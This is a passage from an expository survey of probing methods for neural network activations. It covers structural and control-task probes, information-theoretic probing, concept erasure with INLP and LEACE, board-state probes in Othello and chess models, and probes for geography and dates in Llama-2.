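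They report that squared distances worked better than plain ones, and a likely reason is geometric. If a word in the tree has three others attached to it, each of the three is at distance 1 from that central word and 2 from the other two. With plain distances, any two of the three would have to lie on opposite sides of the centre, which three points can't all do. With squared distances, they can sit one unit from the centre in three perpendicular directions, because the squared distance between any two is then 1 + 1 = 2. The same construction works for every tree. Each edge is a unit step in its own perpendicular direction, and each word sits at the sum of the steps that lead to it from the root.

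This probe computes d(i, j) as a weighted sum of products of pairs of entries of hᵢ − hⱼ, with weights from BᵀB. It is therefore not linear in the strict sense, which would require a weighted sum of the activations' entries themselves. The products serve the same purpose as the coordinate xy that made the XOR points separable.

Hewitt and Manning turn predicted distances into a tree by connecting all the words of a sentence with the set of links that has the smallest total distance. They then measure the share of these links that are true edges. They also fit a second matrix, B, so that ‖Bh‖² matches a word's depth in the tree. The word with the smallest predicted depth is the predicted root. The depths can also give each edge a direction, since the deeper word is the dependent one.

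They tested BERT and ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers on top of word vectors that ignore context. One baseline passed ELMo's word vectors through a recurrent layer with random weights.

| Vectors | Edges recovered | Root identified |
|---|---|---|
| None: each word linked to the next | 48.9% | 2.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors without context | 26.8% | 54.3% |
| Weighted averages of those vectors | 51.7% | 54.3% |
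| Untrained recurrent layer | 59.8% | 64.4% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 88.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 89.4% |

The best layer of BERT-large beats the untrained network by almost 23 points, so the probe can't learn to parse from just any vectors that contain the words and their context. The trees also take up few dimensions. Activations in ELMo and BERT-large have 1,024 entries, but letting B map them to more than 64 or 128 dimensions didn't improve the results further.

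A distance probe with a perfect score would still miss part of the grammar. The squared distance between words i and j is the same in either order, so it can't encode which word governs the other. It also doesn't encode the type of relation, such as subject or object. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) was motivated by these limitations.

The score also depends on which scheme is used to draw the dependency trees. According to *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022), BERT and ELMo matched one standard scheme better than a rival in most languages. It also cites a result from a multilingual version of BERT, in which a single matrix B recovered tree distances in all the languages tested.

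A more serious worry is that the probe may pick up meaning instead of syntax. The two go together in ordinary text, where a word like "chef" is a likely subject for many verbs. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) tested this with "Jabberwocky" sentences, which are grammatical but meaningless. It compared the structural probe with another of the same form, trained to get the final tree right instead of all the distances. Both did worse on nonsense than on normal text with every model tested, and one lost 15.4 points on average. They still beat the baselines in most cases, but for one probe BERT's lead shrank by 53%. Some of the drop may come from BERT and not the probe, because BERT's training text also contained little nonsense. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) still called it unclear whether such probes find abstract syntax or rely on cues such as how close two words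 are in the sentence.

### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Percy Liang raised a broader doubt about probes in the same year. A probe is a trained model, so a high score could mean either that the activations encode parts of speech or that the probe has learned to assign them. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang compared them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

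A held-out test set does not settle the matter, because the same words keep turning up. A probe that memorises "the" as a determiner in training will label it correctly in every new sentence. Hewitt and Liang therefore designed control tasks that reward nothing except this kind of memorisation. They draw a random tag for each word type, meaning each distinct word in the vocabulary, and give that tag to every occurrence of the word regardless of context. "The" might always count as a verb and "ran" as a comma. The tags have no linguistic content, but a probe that recognises a word can still predict its tag on held-out text. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

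selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on control labels.

Each word must get one random tag that is used for all its occurrences. If each occurrence had its own random tag, any probe's held-out accuracy on the control task would be at chance level, and selectivity would just be ordinary accuracy minus a constant. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) omits this detail when it describes control tasks as random labels for inputs.

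Hewitt and Liang also built a control for predicting a word's parent in the dependency tree. They randomly assigned each word type to attach always to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last word. Their probes read the first layer of ELMo. The bilinear probe in the table is the equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words, and the non-linear probes have one hidden layer of 1,000 units.

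| Task and probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, non-linear | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Parent word, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Parent word, non-linear | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe raises its accuracy by a tenth of a point on real part-of-speech tags and by over 21 points on random ones. When predicting parent words, the non-linear probe does slightly better on random rules than on English grammar. The linear probe still gets 71% of the random tags right, so making a probe linear reduces memorisation but doesn't prevent it.

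Dropout, the usual remedy for overfitting, randomly switches off units during training. It didn't reliably improve selectivity, but shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity on parts of speech from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1.

The probes' errors hint at what the extra capacity does. The non-linear probe wrongly tagged names such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural proper nouns much more often than the linear probe did. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the non-linear probe combines evidence that the word is a name with evidence that it ends like a plural, creating a feature that the activation doesn't contain.

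Control tasks also complicate comparisons between layers, such as the order that Tenney and colleagues found in BERT. A linear probe for part of speech scored 97.2 on ELMo's first layer and 96.6 on its second, and researchers had taken such gaps to mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0 on the first. Word identity is a strong clue to part of speech and is easier to read near the input, which may explain the first layer's slightly higher score. An untrained recurrent layer scored 96.3, almost as high as the second layer, with a selectivity of only 20.6.

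Selectivity can be misleading, because a low value isn't always caused by the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaced the classifier with a prompt to the language model and got 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, less than 20 points below its score on the real task. By another test, the same method was the most selective of those compared. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that activations can't contain information about random labels. They do contain it, because they encode the word's identity, which determines its label in the control task.

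Belinkov adds that control tasks suit properties of words and that it's unclear how to extend them to whole sentences. Later researchers have adapted the idea by designing controls for what a probe could exploit in their own data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fits probes to activations from a model's written-out reasoning to predict which activations would let the model solve the problem if patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting an activation's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model.

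### Measuring the effort in bits

Hewitt and Liang had to adjust the size of their probes by hand before the real and random tasks came apart clearly. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that makes this unnecessary. Suppose Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both already share a probe p, the cost is

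−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ),

which is the probe's cross-entropy loss added up over the data. Without a probe, each of K equally likely labels costs log₂ K bits. But Bob doesn't have the probe at first, so the full price must include the cost of the probe itself.

Voita and Titov account for the probe's complexity in two ways. The variational code counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, with fewer bits for weights that need little precision. In the online code, Alice sends a small first block of labels uncompressed, and she and Bob each train the same probe on it, so she never has to send the weights. She uses that probe to compress the next block, then both retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat this until all the labels are sent. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the activations, the probe becomes accurate early and most blocks take few bits. A probe that has to memorise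 the vocabulary word by word stays inaccurate for longer, so the total number of bits is higher.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with a probe that has two hidden layers. The training set contains 950,028 words and 45 possible tags, so sending the tags without a probe would take about 5.5 bits per word, or 5.2 million bits in total.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags | Online code, random tags |
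|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbit | 302 kbit |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbit | 515 kbit |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbit | 717 kbit |

On the vectors without context, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, yet the real tags take far fewer bits to encode. In layer 1, the accuracies differ by less than 6 points, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits. The two codes give similar results, and codelengths change little across ten probe settings, while accuracy is less stable.

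The codelength still depends on the activations, the family of probes and the training procedure. It measures how easily a particular kind of learner can pick up a property from the activations, which is a clearer question than whether the activations encode that property.

### The case for the most powerful probe

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), by Pimentel and colleagues, attacked the preference for simple probes altogether. If the aim of probing is to estimate how much information an activation h contains about a property z, then the right quantity is their mutual information. A probe's average loss is H(z | h) plus the gap due to its limits, so

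I(z; h) = H(z) − H(z | h) = H(z) − loss + gap.

The gap is never negative, so H(z) − loss is a lower bound on the information. The best available probe gives the tightest bound, and restricting the probe to weighted sums makes the estimate worse. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that finds linguistic structure and one that learns the task.

BERT computes its activations from the sentence, so by the data processing inequality they can't contain more information about the sentence's grammar than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce the same activations, the activations contain exactly as much. The same would be true of an untrained network that keeps its inputs distinct, so even a perfect estimate of the mutual information between activations and grammar wouldn't show what BERT has learned.

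Pimentel and colleagues suggest comparing the activation h with a degraded version of itself, c(h), instead. The control function c might replace each contextual vector with a static embedding of the word. The difference I(z; h) − I(z; c(h)) then measures how much information about z the context adds.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, replied that Hewitt and Liang's distinction is valid in information theory. They show that control tasks and control functions have the same error apart from irrelevant terms, and the two criteria agreed closely in their experiments. Researchers should therefore choose much the same probe by either method.

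A more basic reply is Alain and Bengio's point that mutual information doesn't measure how easy the information is to use. A linear probe tests whether a linear function can extract it. Voita and Titov's codelength also reflects ease of use, so two layers with the same information can have very different codelengths. Pimentel and others moved towards this position in a second 2020 paper, where they recommended plotting probes' accuracy against their complexity and looking for probes that combine high accuracy with low complexity. Their original argument still shows that "the activations contain information about grammar" is an empty finding if it refers to mutual information, so a claim based on a probe has to specify the kind of probe used.

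### Properties that the task did not need

Even a selective linear probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe reads. To study this, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) built control datasets in which every example has the same value of some property, such as tense. The property never helps distinguish one answer from another in such data, so tracking it would not improve the performance of a network trained on them. Belinkov reports that probes could still learn to predict the property from these networks.

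This means that being able to decode information from a network doesn't show that the network learned it because the task required it. Networks pass on much of their input whether or not the task requires it. In an extreme case, a linear probe recovers 96% of parts of speech from ELMo's untrained layer.

Other researchers intervened on the activations. Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) probed a language model for whether a subject is singular or plural, then nudged the activations in the direction that improved the probe's prediction. This barely affected the model's performance on general text, but improved it on sentences that test whether verbs agree with their subjects. They concluded that a probe can find features the model uses. Their intervention shows that changing the activations in this way affects the output, but not how much the model normally relies on the information the probe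 found. Researchers can test that by removing the information and seeing what the model gets wrong.

### Erasing a property

Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed a property, such as part of speech, from a language model's activations and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. They called this method amnesic probing. They removed the property with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues had introduced in 2020.

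1. Fit a linear classifier to the activations, with weights w.
2. Remove the component along w from every activation: h′ = h − (w·h)w / ‖w‖².
3. Fit a new classifier to the results, and repeat until no classifier does better than guessing.

The six-point example of true and false statements shows why one round of INLP may not be enough. The true statements lie at (−1, −2), (1, 0) and (3, 2), and the false ones at (−3, −2), (−1, 0) and (1, 2). Logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1), and removing it moves every point onto the diagonal x = y. The true statements land at −1.5, 0.5 and 2.5 in both coordinates, and the false ones at −2.5, −0.5 and 1.5. A threshold at zero still classifies four of the six correctly, so INLP then removes the direction (1, 1). This moves all six points to the origin, which erases the unrelated feature along with the truth labels.

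LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, avoids this damage. It relies on a theorem that no linear probe can beat a constant guess on cross-entropy if and only if all classes have the same mean activation.

A linear probe can beat the best constant guess if and only if the classes' mean activations are not all equal. Cross-entropy is convex in the activation, so replacing every activation with its class mean can't raise the probe's average loss. If the means are all equal, the probe then makes the same prediction for every example, so its original loss can't have been lower than that of the best constant guess. If two means differ, adding a small weight along their difference to the best constant guess lowers the loss.

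It is therefore enough to make the class means equal, and LEACE does so with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations. For two classes, with θ the difference in means, μ the overall mean and Σ the covariance matrix of all the activations, the solution is

h′ = h − θ · [θᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [θᵀΣ⁻¹θ].

The fraction measures the property along the direction of the covariance-corrected mass-mean probe, and the subtraction moves each point along the difference in means. In the example, θ is (2, 0) and the fraction is (x − y)/2, so each point (x, y) moves to (y, y). The true and false statements both land on (−2, −2), (0, 0) and (2, 2), which removes the truth labels and leaves the unrelated feature intact. The points move by an average squared distance of 1, compared with 6⅓ when INLP sends them all to the origin.

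Both methods erase only what a linear probe can detect. The two XOR classes have the same mean, (½, ½), so LEACE wouldn't move them, though a curved boundary separates them perfectly. The theorem also applies to cross-entropy, not accuracy. If one class has the values −1, −1 and 2 and the other has 1, 1 and −2, both means are zero, yet a threshold at zero classifies two thirds of the points correctly.

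Using INLP, Elazar and colleagues found that erasing some properties that were easy to decode with a probe made little difference to the model's predictions. This contradicts the assumption in earlier work that a good linear probe identifies features the network uses. The finding is compatible with Giulianelli and colleagues' result, which concerned one property and sentences chosen to depend on it.

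If performance falls after INLP is used to erase a property, INLP may have destroyed other features along with it. INLP also removes more directions for some properties than for others, so removing the same number of random directions gives a baseline for this damage. If performance does not fall, the model may be using a non-linear copy of the property, or later layers may reconstruct it from what is left.

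Models may be more likely to use properties that probes can extract easily. Lovering and colleagues (2021) found that the more easily a probe could extract a property, by Voita and Titov's measure, the more a model's predictions tended to agree with that property. This is a correlation, so it can help researchers choose which properties to test by intervention, but it doesn't replace those tests.

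### Belinkov's advice and a later revision

In a survey published in a journal in 2022, Belinkov responded to this dispute with recommendations that depend on the researcher's question. Every study should compare its scores with a baseline and an upper bound, the latter taken from human performance or from a model trained specifically to predict the property. Studies should also use control tasks when probing for properties of words and control datasets when probing for properties of sentences. Researchers should measure the probe's complexity to learn how easy a property is to extract, and intervene on the model's representations to learn whether the model uses it.

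Where possible, he recommends methods without trained parameters, which avoid the question of what the probe has learned. One such method reads grammatical links directly from the distances between word vectors. He does not expect any study to run every control.

The survey also points out that researchers can probe only for properties that someone has already defined and annotated, and no control removes this limit. In practice this favours English and the categories of existing linguistic datasets, while a network may organise language by categories that nobody has thought to label.

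Belinkov's controls don't change a probe's score but add a baseline to compare it with. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue that a random network isn't a sufficient baseline, because the difference between its scores and those of a trained network can vanish. In a simulation, they passed two hidden quantities through fixed random functions and then through a small network. When the network had about 100 units or more, a linear probe recovered both quantities almost perfectly, even if the network was untrained.

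They propose three further tests. The first reverses the regression and measures the share of the activations' variance that the property can predict. In the six-point example, the weighted sum x − y gives the truth label exactly, so the probe's R² is 1. But truth accounts for only 1 of the total variance of 6⅓, so the reverse R² is 0.16. The second test checks whether the activations change linearly with the property along the directions in which they vary most. The third fits a probe to pictures in one drawing style and scores it on the same layouts in another style.

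In the simulation, reverse R² levelled off near 0.2 for random networks. At 1,024 units, it was 0.99 for networks trained with a penalty on large weights and 0.78 for those trained without one, although ordinary R² was 1.000 for both. Six pretrained image models had more structure than random features, but the properties tested did not come close to dominating their representations.

Reverse R² is a harsh standard for language models. A model that encodes grammar, topic, tone and much else can't devote most of the variance in its activations to each of them, and Hewitt and Manning expected from the start that parse trees would occupy only a small part of the space. A low value shows that a property doesn't dominate the activations, but few researchers who probe language models have claimed that one does. The test that changes the drawing style doesn't penalize a property for sharing the activations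 with others, so it carries over best to text.

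## 2022 to 2023: board positions inside a model trained on game moves

Linguists supply the labels for grammar, but the rules of a board game fix the position after any list of moves, so a program can label every activation correctly. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed chess for this reason, but tested its models with prompts instead of examining their activations. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues probed the activations of a model trained on Othello, a simpler game.

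### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, which starts with two discs of each colour in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so the list of moves doesn't show the position directly.

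Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer with 512-dimensional activations and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square outside the central four. Li and colleagues trained it to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves, and gave it no information about the rules, the board or the colours. They trained a second copy on about 140,000 championship games.

On new games, the first model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues removed all games that open with C5, a quarter of the possible games, from the training data. The resulting model made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

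They then fitted a probe for each of the 64 squares, with three possible answers: black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Hewitt and Liang had shown that a probe with one hidden layer, like the non-linear probe used here, can learn a task by itself. But on the untrained network this probe got a quarter of the squares wrong, so it couldn't recover the board from just any activations that contain the moves. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained model represents the board, and that the representation appears "nonlinear in an essential way".

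### From black and white to mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) overturned the second half of that conclusion. They probed the same model trained on random games, but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the current player.

| Probe | Accuracy, first layer probed | Accuracy, best layer |
|---|---|---|
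| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Non-linear: black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

The square D5 shows why the label matters. White starts on D5 and E4, and black on D4 and E5. Suppose "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. (The opposite convention would only swap the two words.)

| Position | Next to move | Colour of D5 | Relative label of D5 |
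|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Black | White | Yours |
| Black plays C5, which flips D5 | White | Black | Yours |
| White plays C6, which flips D5 back | Black | White | Yours |

D5 changes colour twice, but its relative label is "yours" in all three positions in the table. D4 stays black while its label goes from "mine" to "yours" and back. If the model stores "yours" as a direction, the activation's component along D5's "yours" direction is the same in all three positions, so a probe can't use it to determine whether D5 is black or white.

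Adding information about whose turn it is doesn't help a linear probe. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 if black moves next and −1 if white does. With black as 1 and white as −1, the colour of the disc is

colour = m × t.

The colour depends on m and t in an XOR pattern, so no weighted sum of the two gives it. A probe with a hidden layer can compute their product, which explains why Li and colleagues' non-linear probes succeeded.

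This also explains why the linear probes reached only about 75% accuracy. A linear probe can easily detect empty squares, because a square is empty if its token has not appeared in the list of moves. By Li and colleagues' figures, 53% of squares are empty on average. A probe that identified all of these and guessed the colour of every disc would be right 76% of the time.

The relative labels suit the game because the rules are the same for both players. A move is legal if a line of "yours" discs separates it from a "mine" disc. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found that a linear probe succeeds with relative labels, even on a model with one layer.

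The untrained network in Nanda and colleagues' comparison is a poor baseline because its reported accuracy, 34% to 37%, is lower than a probe would get by always answering "empty". Their comparison also includes a harder baseline, which picks the most likely state of each square at each point in the game and is right 61.8% of the time. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends judging a probe by how much of the distance it covers between a floor, the score that simple inputs already allow, and a ceiling, the best score that the full input allows. In Othello the ceiling is 100%, because the moves determine the board. With 61.8% as the floor, the linear probe for black and white covers 35% of the distance, and the one for relative labels covers 99%.

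A linear probe may fail because the researcher chose the wrong label. Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model, and give an example from physics. Suppose a unit's activation always equals the square of the distance between two objects. A researcher could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and squared distance is the more natural quantity in Newton's law of gravity.

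This flexibility weakens the linear representation hypothesis somewhat, since a researcher who tries enough labels may find one that a linear probe can predict. The Othello relabelling is hard to dismiss on those grounds because it is a single simple change, it worked on 1,000 held-out games, and it led to a successful intervention.

### Editing the board

Both groups edited the board in the model's activations while leaving the list of moves unchanged. Suppose black has opened with C5, so D5 is black. White can reply with C4, C6 or E6. If D5 were white instead, C6 would be illegal because it would trap nothing, while B5, D3 and F5 would become legal. If the model uses the board that the probe reads, changing D5 in the activations should change the model's predictions to match the new legal moves.

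Li and colleagues made such edits by gradient descent. They kept the probe fixed and adjusted the activation x:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where L is the cross-entropy between the probe's output and the edited board, and α sets the size of each step. They applied this to the last token's activation from the fourth layer onwards, repeating it at each later layer because the model's own computation partly undid the change.

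The researchers scored each edit by comparing the model's N most likely moves with the N legal moves on the edited board, counting both the wrong moves included and the legal moves missed. For 1,000 edited boards that can arise in legal play, the average fell from 2.68 errors without the edit to 0.12 with it. For another 1,000 that can't, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is more impressive because the model can't have learned its answers from games that reached those boards.

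Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient descent with one addition at each layer,

x′ = x + αp,

where p is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty". Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors on average, about the same as the older method's 0.12. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction, which cut the errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

Compared with a probe score, these edits are much stronger evidence that the model uses the board to choose moves, but they don't show that it always needs the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board. As the board fills up after that, each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so simpler cues may be enough. Edits still worked in the second half of the game, reducing the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues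 suggest that the model has several mechanisms for finding legal moves and that only some use the full board.

### Chess and human games

The methods that worked for random games gave poor results on the model trained on human games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected the championship dataset was too small. He trained transformers to predict the next character in the written records of 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess. The larger model, with 16 layers, made legal moves 99.8% of the time.

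Each chess probe classifies a square into one of 13 categories: empty, or one of six kinds of piece in either colour. Karvonen fitted one set of probes to white's moves and another to black's. This has the same effect as Nanda and colleagues' relabelling, because "black" always means "mine" when black is moving. The best probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 74.7% on an untrained network.

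Karvonen also edited the model's internal representation of the board by subtracting the probe's direction for a piece that the model was about to move. He then sampled new moves and checked whether they were legal with that piece gone. The edit raised the share of legal moves from 40.5% to 92.0%, since without it the model usually went on moving the missing piece. But in one example, removing a pawn also made the probe's readings of the other pawns less distinct.

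Because the games were played by humans, Karvonen could also probe for the players' strength. A linear probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. Adding a direction for high skill to the larger model's activations raised its win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves. In games from the normal starting position, the win rate rose only from 69.6% to 72.3%. Karvonen suggests that after random moves, the model predicts the moves weak players would make.

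Training on enough human games can thus produce an accurate and usable board representation. The representation may still be incoherent, meaning that the model treats the same position differently depending on the moves that led to it.

### One board or many fragments?

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested coherence without using activations. They checked whether the model allows the same continuations after two openings that lead to the same position, and different continuations after different positions.

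Researchers trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. In a model trained on random routes, a linear probe found the current intersection 99% of the time, but when two routes led to the same state, the model allowed the same continuations only half the time. A street map the researchers drew from the model's routes contained impossible streets, so a probe can be nearly perfect even when the model's map is incoherent.

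Li and colleagues' Othello model trained on random games scored 0.98 on a test of whether a model treats a position the same way when different openings lead to it, while their model trained on championship games scored 0.00. A position counts as a failure if even one sampled continuation of one opening contains a move with a probability of 1% or less after the other. Many legal moves might be ones that experts rarely play, so small differences in probability could make the championship model fail. In a second test without this problem, the researchers replaced 10% of the models' moves with random legal ones. The model trained on random games still completed 97% of games legally, and the championship model only 5%.

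*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the contrast to the training data. It argues that a model recovers the structure of a world only as far as its training data require. Random games reach positions that experts avoid, so a model needs a reliable internal representation of the board to predict legal moves in them. The paper also distinguishes a weak sense of "world model", in which the state is decodable, from a strong one, in which the representation must also be coherent, affect the model's predictions and support generalization. It counts a model trained on enough random Othello games as having a world model in the strong sense.

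It is also unclear how Othello-GPT computes the board. Some researchers who have studied its internal workings believe it uses many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board, rather than one general algorithm. For example, one rule might be that the disc on D5 flips if the last move was C5, D5 belonged to the opponent and E5 belonged to the player.

A board assembled from local rules is still a board if later layers use it, so such local rules don't refute the probe results. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looks for units that follow such rules, yet describes the model as first updating a board and then using it to find legal moves. The architecture makes local rules likely. As Nanda and colleagues point out, updating the board one move at a time would require as many layers as the game has moves, and Othello-GPT has eight. Local rules make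 errors more likely in unusual positions, and a probe's average score could hide those errors.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues made the most direct challenge in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They tested whether models use the board when they learn something new. They gave every Othello position a random label, 0 or 1, trained a model further on a small sample of labelled games, and recorded its predictions for other games. They repeated this with many random labellings. A model that uses the board should make the same prediction for games that end in the same position, and often different predictions for games that end in different positions.

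A transformer pretrained on Othello moves scored 0.703 out of 1 for treating equal positions alike and 0.624 for distinguishing different ones. An untrained transformer scored 0.708 and 0.843. Learning to predict moves had not improved either score, and had made the model worse at distinguishing positions. The trained models tended to group different positions that had the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a model to output the whole board, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right, so they concluded that it recovers "enough of" the board for its original task of predicting moves.

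This conflicts with the probe results less than it seems to. At 99.6% accuracy per square, a probe would get all 64 squares right only 77% of the time if its errors were independent. Nanda and colleagues' late-game results also suggest that the model can find legal moves without a complete board. Editing activations tests what a model's existing computation uses, but the 2025 test measures what the model learns easily from new examples. Training on new labels may favour features that indicate legal moves even if the board is also present in the activations.

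*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tests a wider range of models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and defends the hypothesis that models trained on Othello moves learn the board. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) argues that the Othello evidence supports a more limited claim, that the model uses a representation of the board within the game. A system can reason well with a map it has acquired, the paper argues, and still be unable to acquire another.

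## October 2023: Gurnee and Tegmark probe for space and time

Othello-GPT and the chess models learned to represent a board whose state follows exactly from a list of moves. Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether models trained on ordinary text learn anything comparable about the real world, and tried to extract a map of it from a model's activations. Researchers had been extracting rough maps from text since 2009 with much simpler tools.

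### Maps from word statistics

In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) estimated the positions of 50 large US cities from newspaper articles, without using coordinates as labels. They used latent semantic analysis, which counts how often each word occurs in each paragraph and compresses each word's counts into a vector of 300 numbers. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. They computed the similarity of every pair of cities and applied multidimensional scaling, which arranges points on a plane so that similar ones lie close together.

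With articles from the *Wall Street Journal*, one axis of the resulting map had a correlation of 0.61 with longitude and the other 0.32 with latitude. The *New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times* gave correlations between 0.29 and 0.44. The method can't distinguish north from south or east from west. For comparison, 28 students in Memphis marked the same cities on a sheet of paper, and the average positions they marked had correlations of about 0.8 with the true ones.

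News stories often open with a city's name and its state, so Memphis and Nashville might have similar vectors only because "Tennessee" follows both. Louwerse and Zwaan therefore also counted how often two cities' names occur within five words of each other in a trillion-word collection. The correlations were 0.36 for longitude and 0.32 for latitude, so newspaper style can't be the whole explanation. *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (2012) extended the idea to Middle Earth, using the text of *The Lord of the Rings*.

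In *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes* (2015), Gupta, Boleda and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to static word embeddings, using facts about 260 countries and 1,645 cities from Freebase, a public database, as labels. They tested the regressions on countries and cities left out of the fit. Among the numerical facts about countries, they predicted latitude and longitude best. For the held-out cities, the distances between predicted positions correlated with the real distances at 0.88. The similarity of the cities' raw vectors correlated with distance more weakly, at −0.45.

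Gupta and colleagues' other results show how a probe can succeed indirectly. Few people write about countries' telephone codes, but the probe predicted them well because the first digit depends on the region. African codes start with 2, and European codes start with 3 or 4. The probe did worse than guessing the mean on the numerical country codes assigned by the standards body ISO, which follow alphabetical order. The model also put Nauru and French Polynesia in the Indian Ocean, near Seychelles and Mauritius, which suggests that it used the type of place as a clue to its location.

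In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) extended the method to language models that process context. They put the names of 3,527 cities into short sentences such as "She moved to X" and averaged the activations of the last four layers. Their probes missed by 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres on average, which is accurate enough to identify the continent but little more.

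As a control, Liétard and colleagues shuffled the coordinates among the cities and measured how much lower the error was with the real coordinates. For linear probes on cities, the reduction was 36% with GPT-2, 45% with the smaller BERT and 56% with the larger one. It was 50% with static embeddings, which ignore context, so only the larger BERT did better than they did. Liétard and colleagues judged the models' geographic knowledge "limited". But the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa, a related model, did better than the smaller ones, which suggests that much larger models might do better still.

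### Six datasets of names

Gurnee and Tegmark probed Meta's Llama-2 models, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and the smaller Pythia models. They assembled six datasets, three for space and three for time.

| Dataset | Names | What the probe predicts | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 39,585 | Latitude and longitude | Los Angeles, Caspian Sea, St. Peter's Basilica |
| United States | 29,997 | Latitude and longitude | Fenway Park, Riverside County |
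| New York City | 19,838 | Latitude and longitude | Borden Avenue Bridge |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death, 1000 BC to AD 2000 | Cleopatra, Dante Alighieri, Carl Sagan |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date, 1950 to 2020 | Queen's "Bohemian Rhapsody" |
| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | Publication date, 2010 to 2020 | A headline about pilgrims arriving in Mecca during the pandemic |

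The world places come from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. Gurnee and Tegmark kept only places whose Wikipedia article had at least 5,000 views over three years, to leave out those that a model has probably never encountered. Because the source was the English Wikipedia, the list leans towards English-speaking countries and includes many more railway stations from the United Kingdom than from anywhere else.

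Gurnee and Tegmark also kept all of an artist's songs together in either the training set or the test set, and did the same with the buildings of a New York complex, such as an airport. Otherwise, a probe trained on some Queen songs could use the band's identity to date others in the test set.

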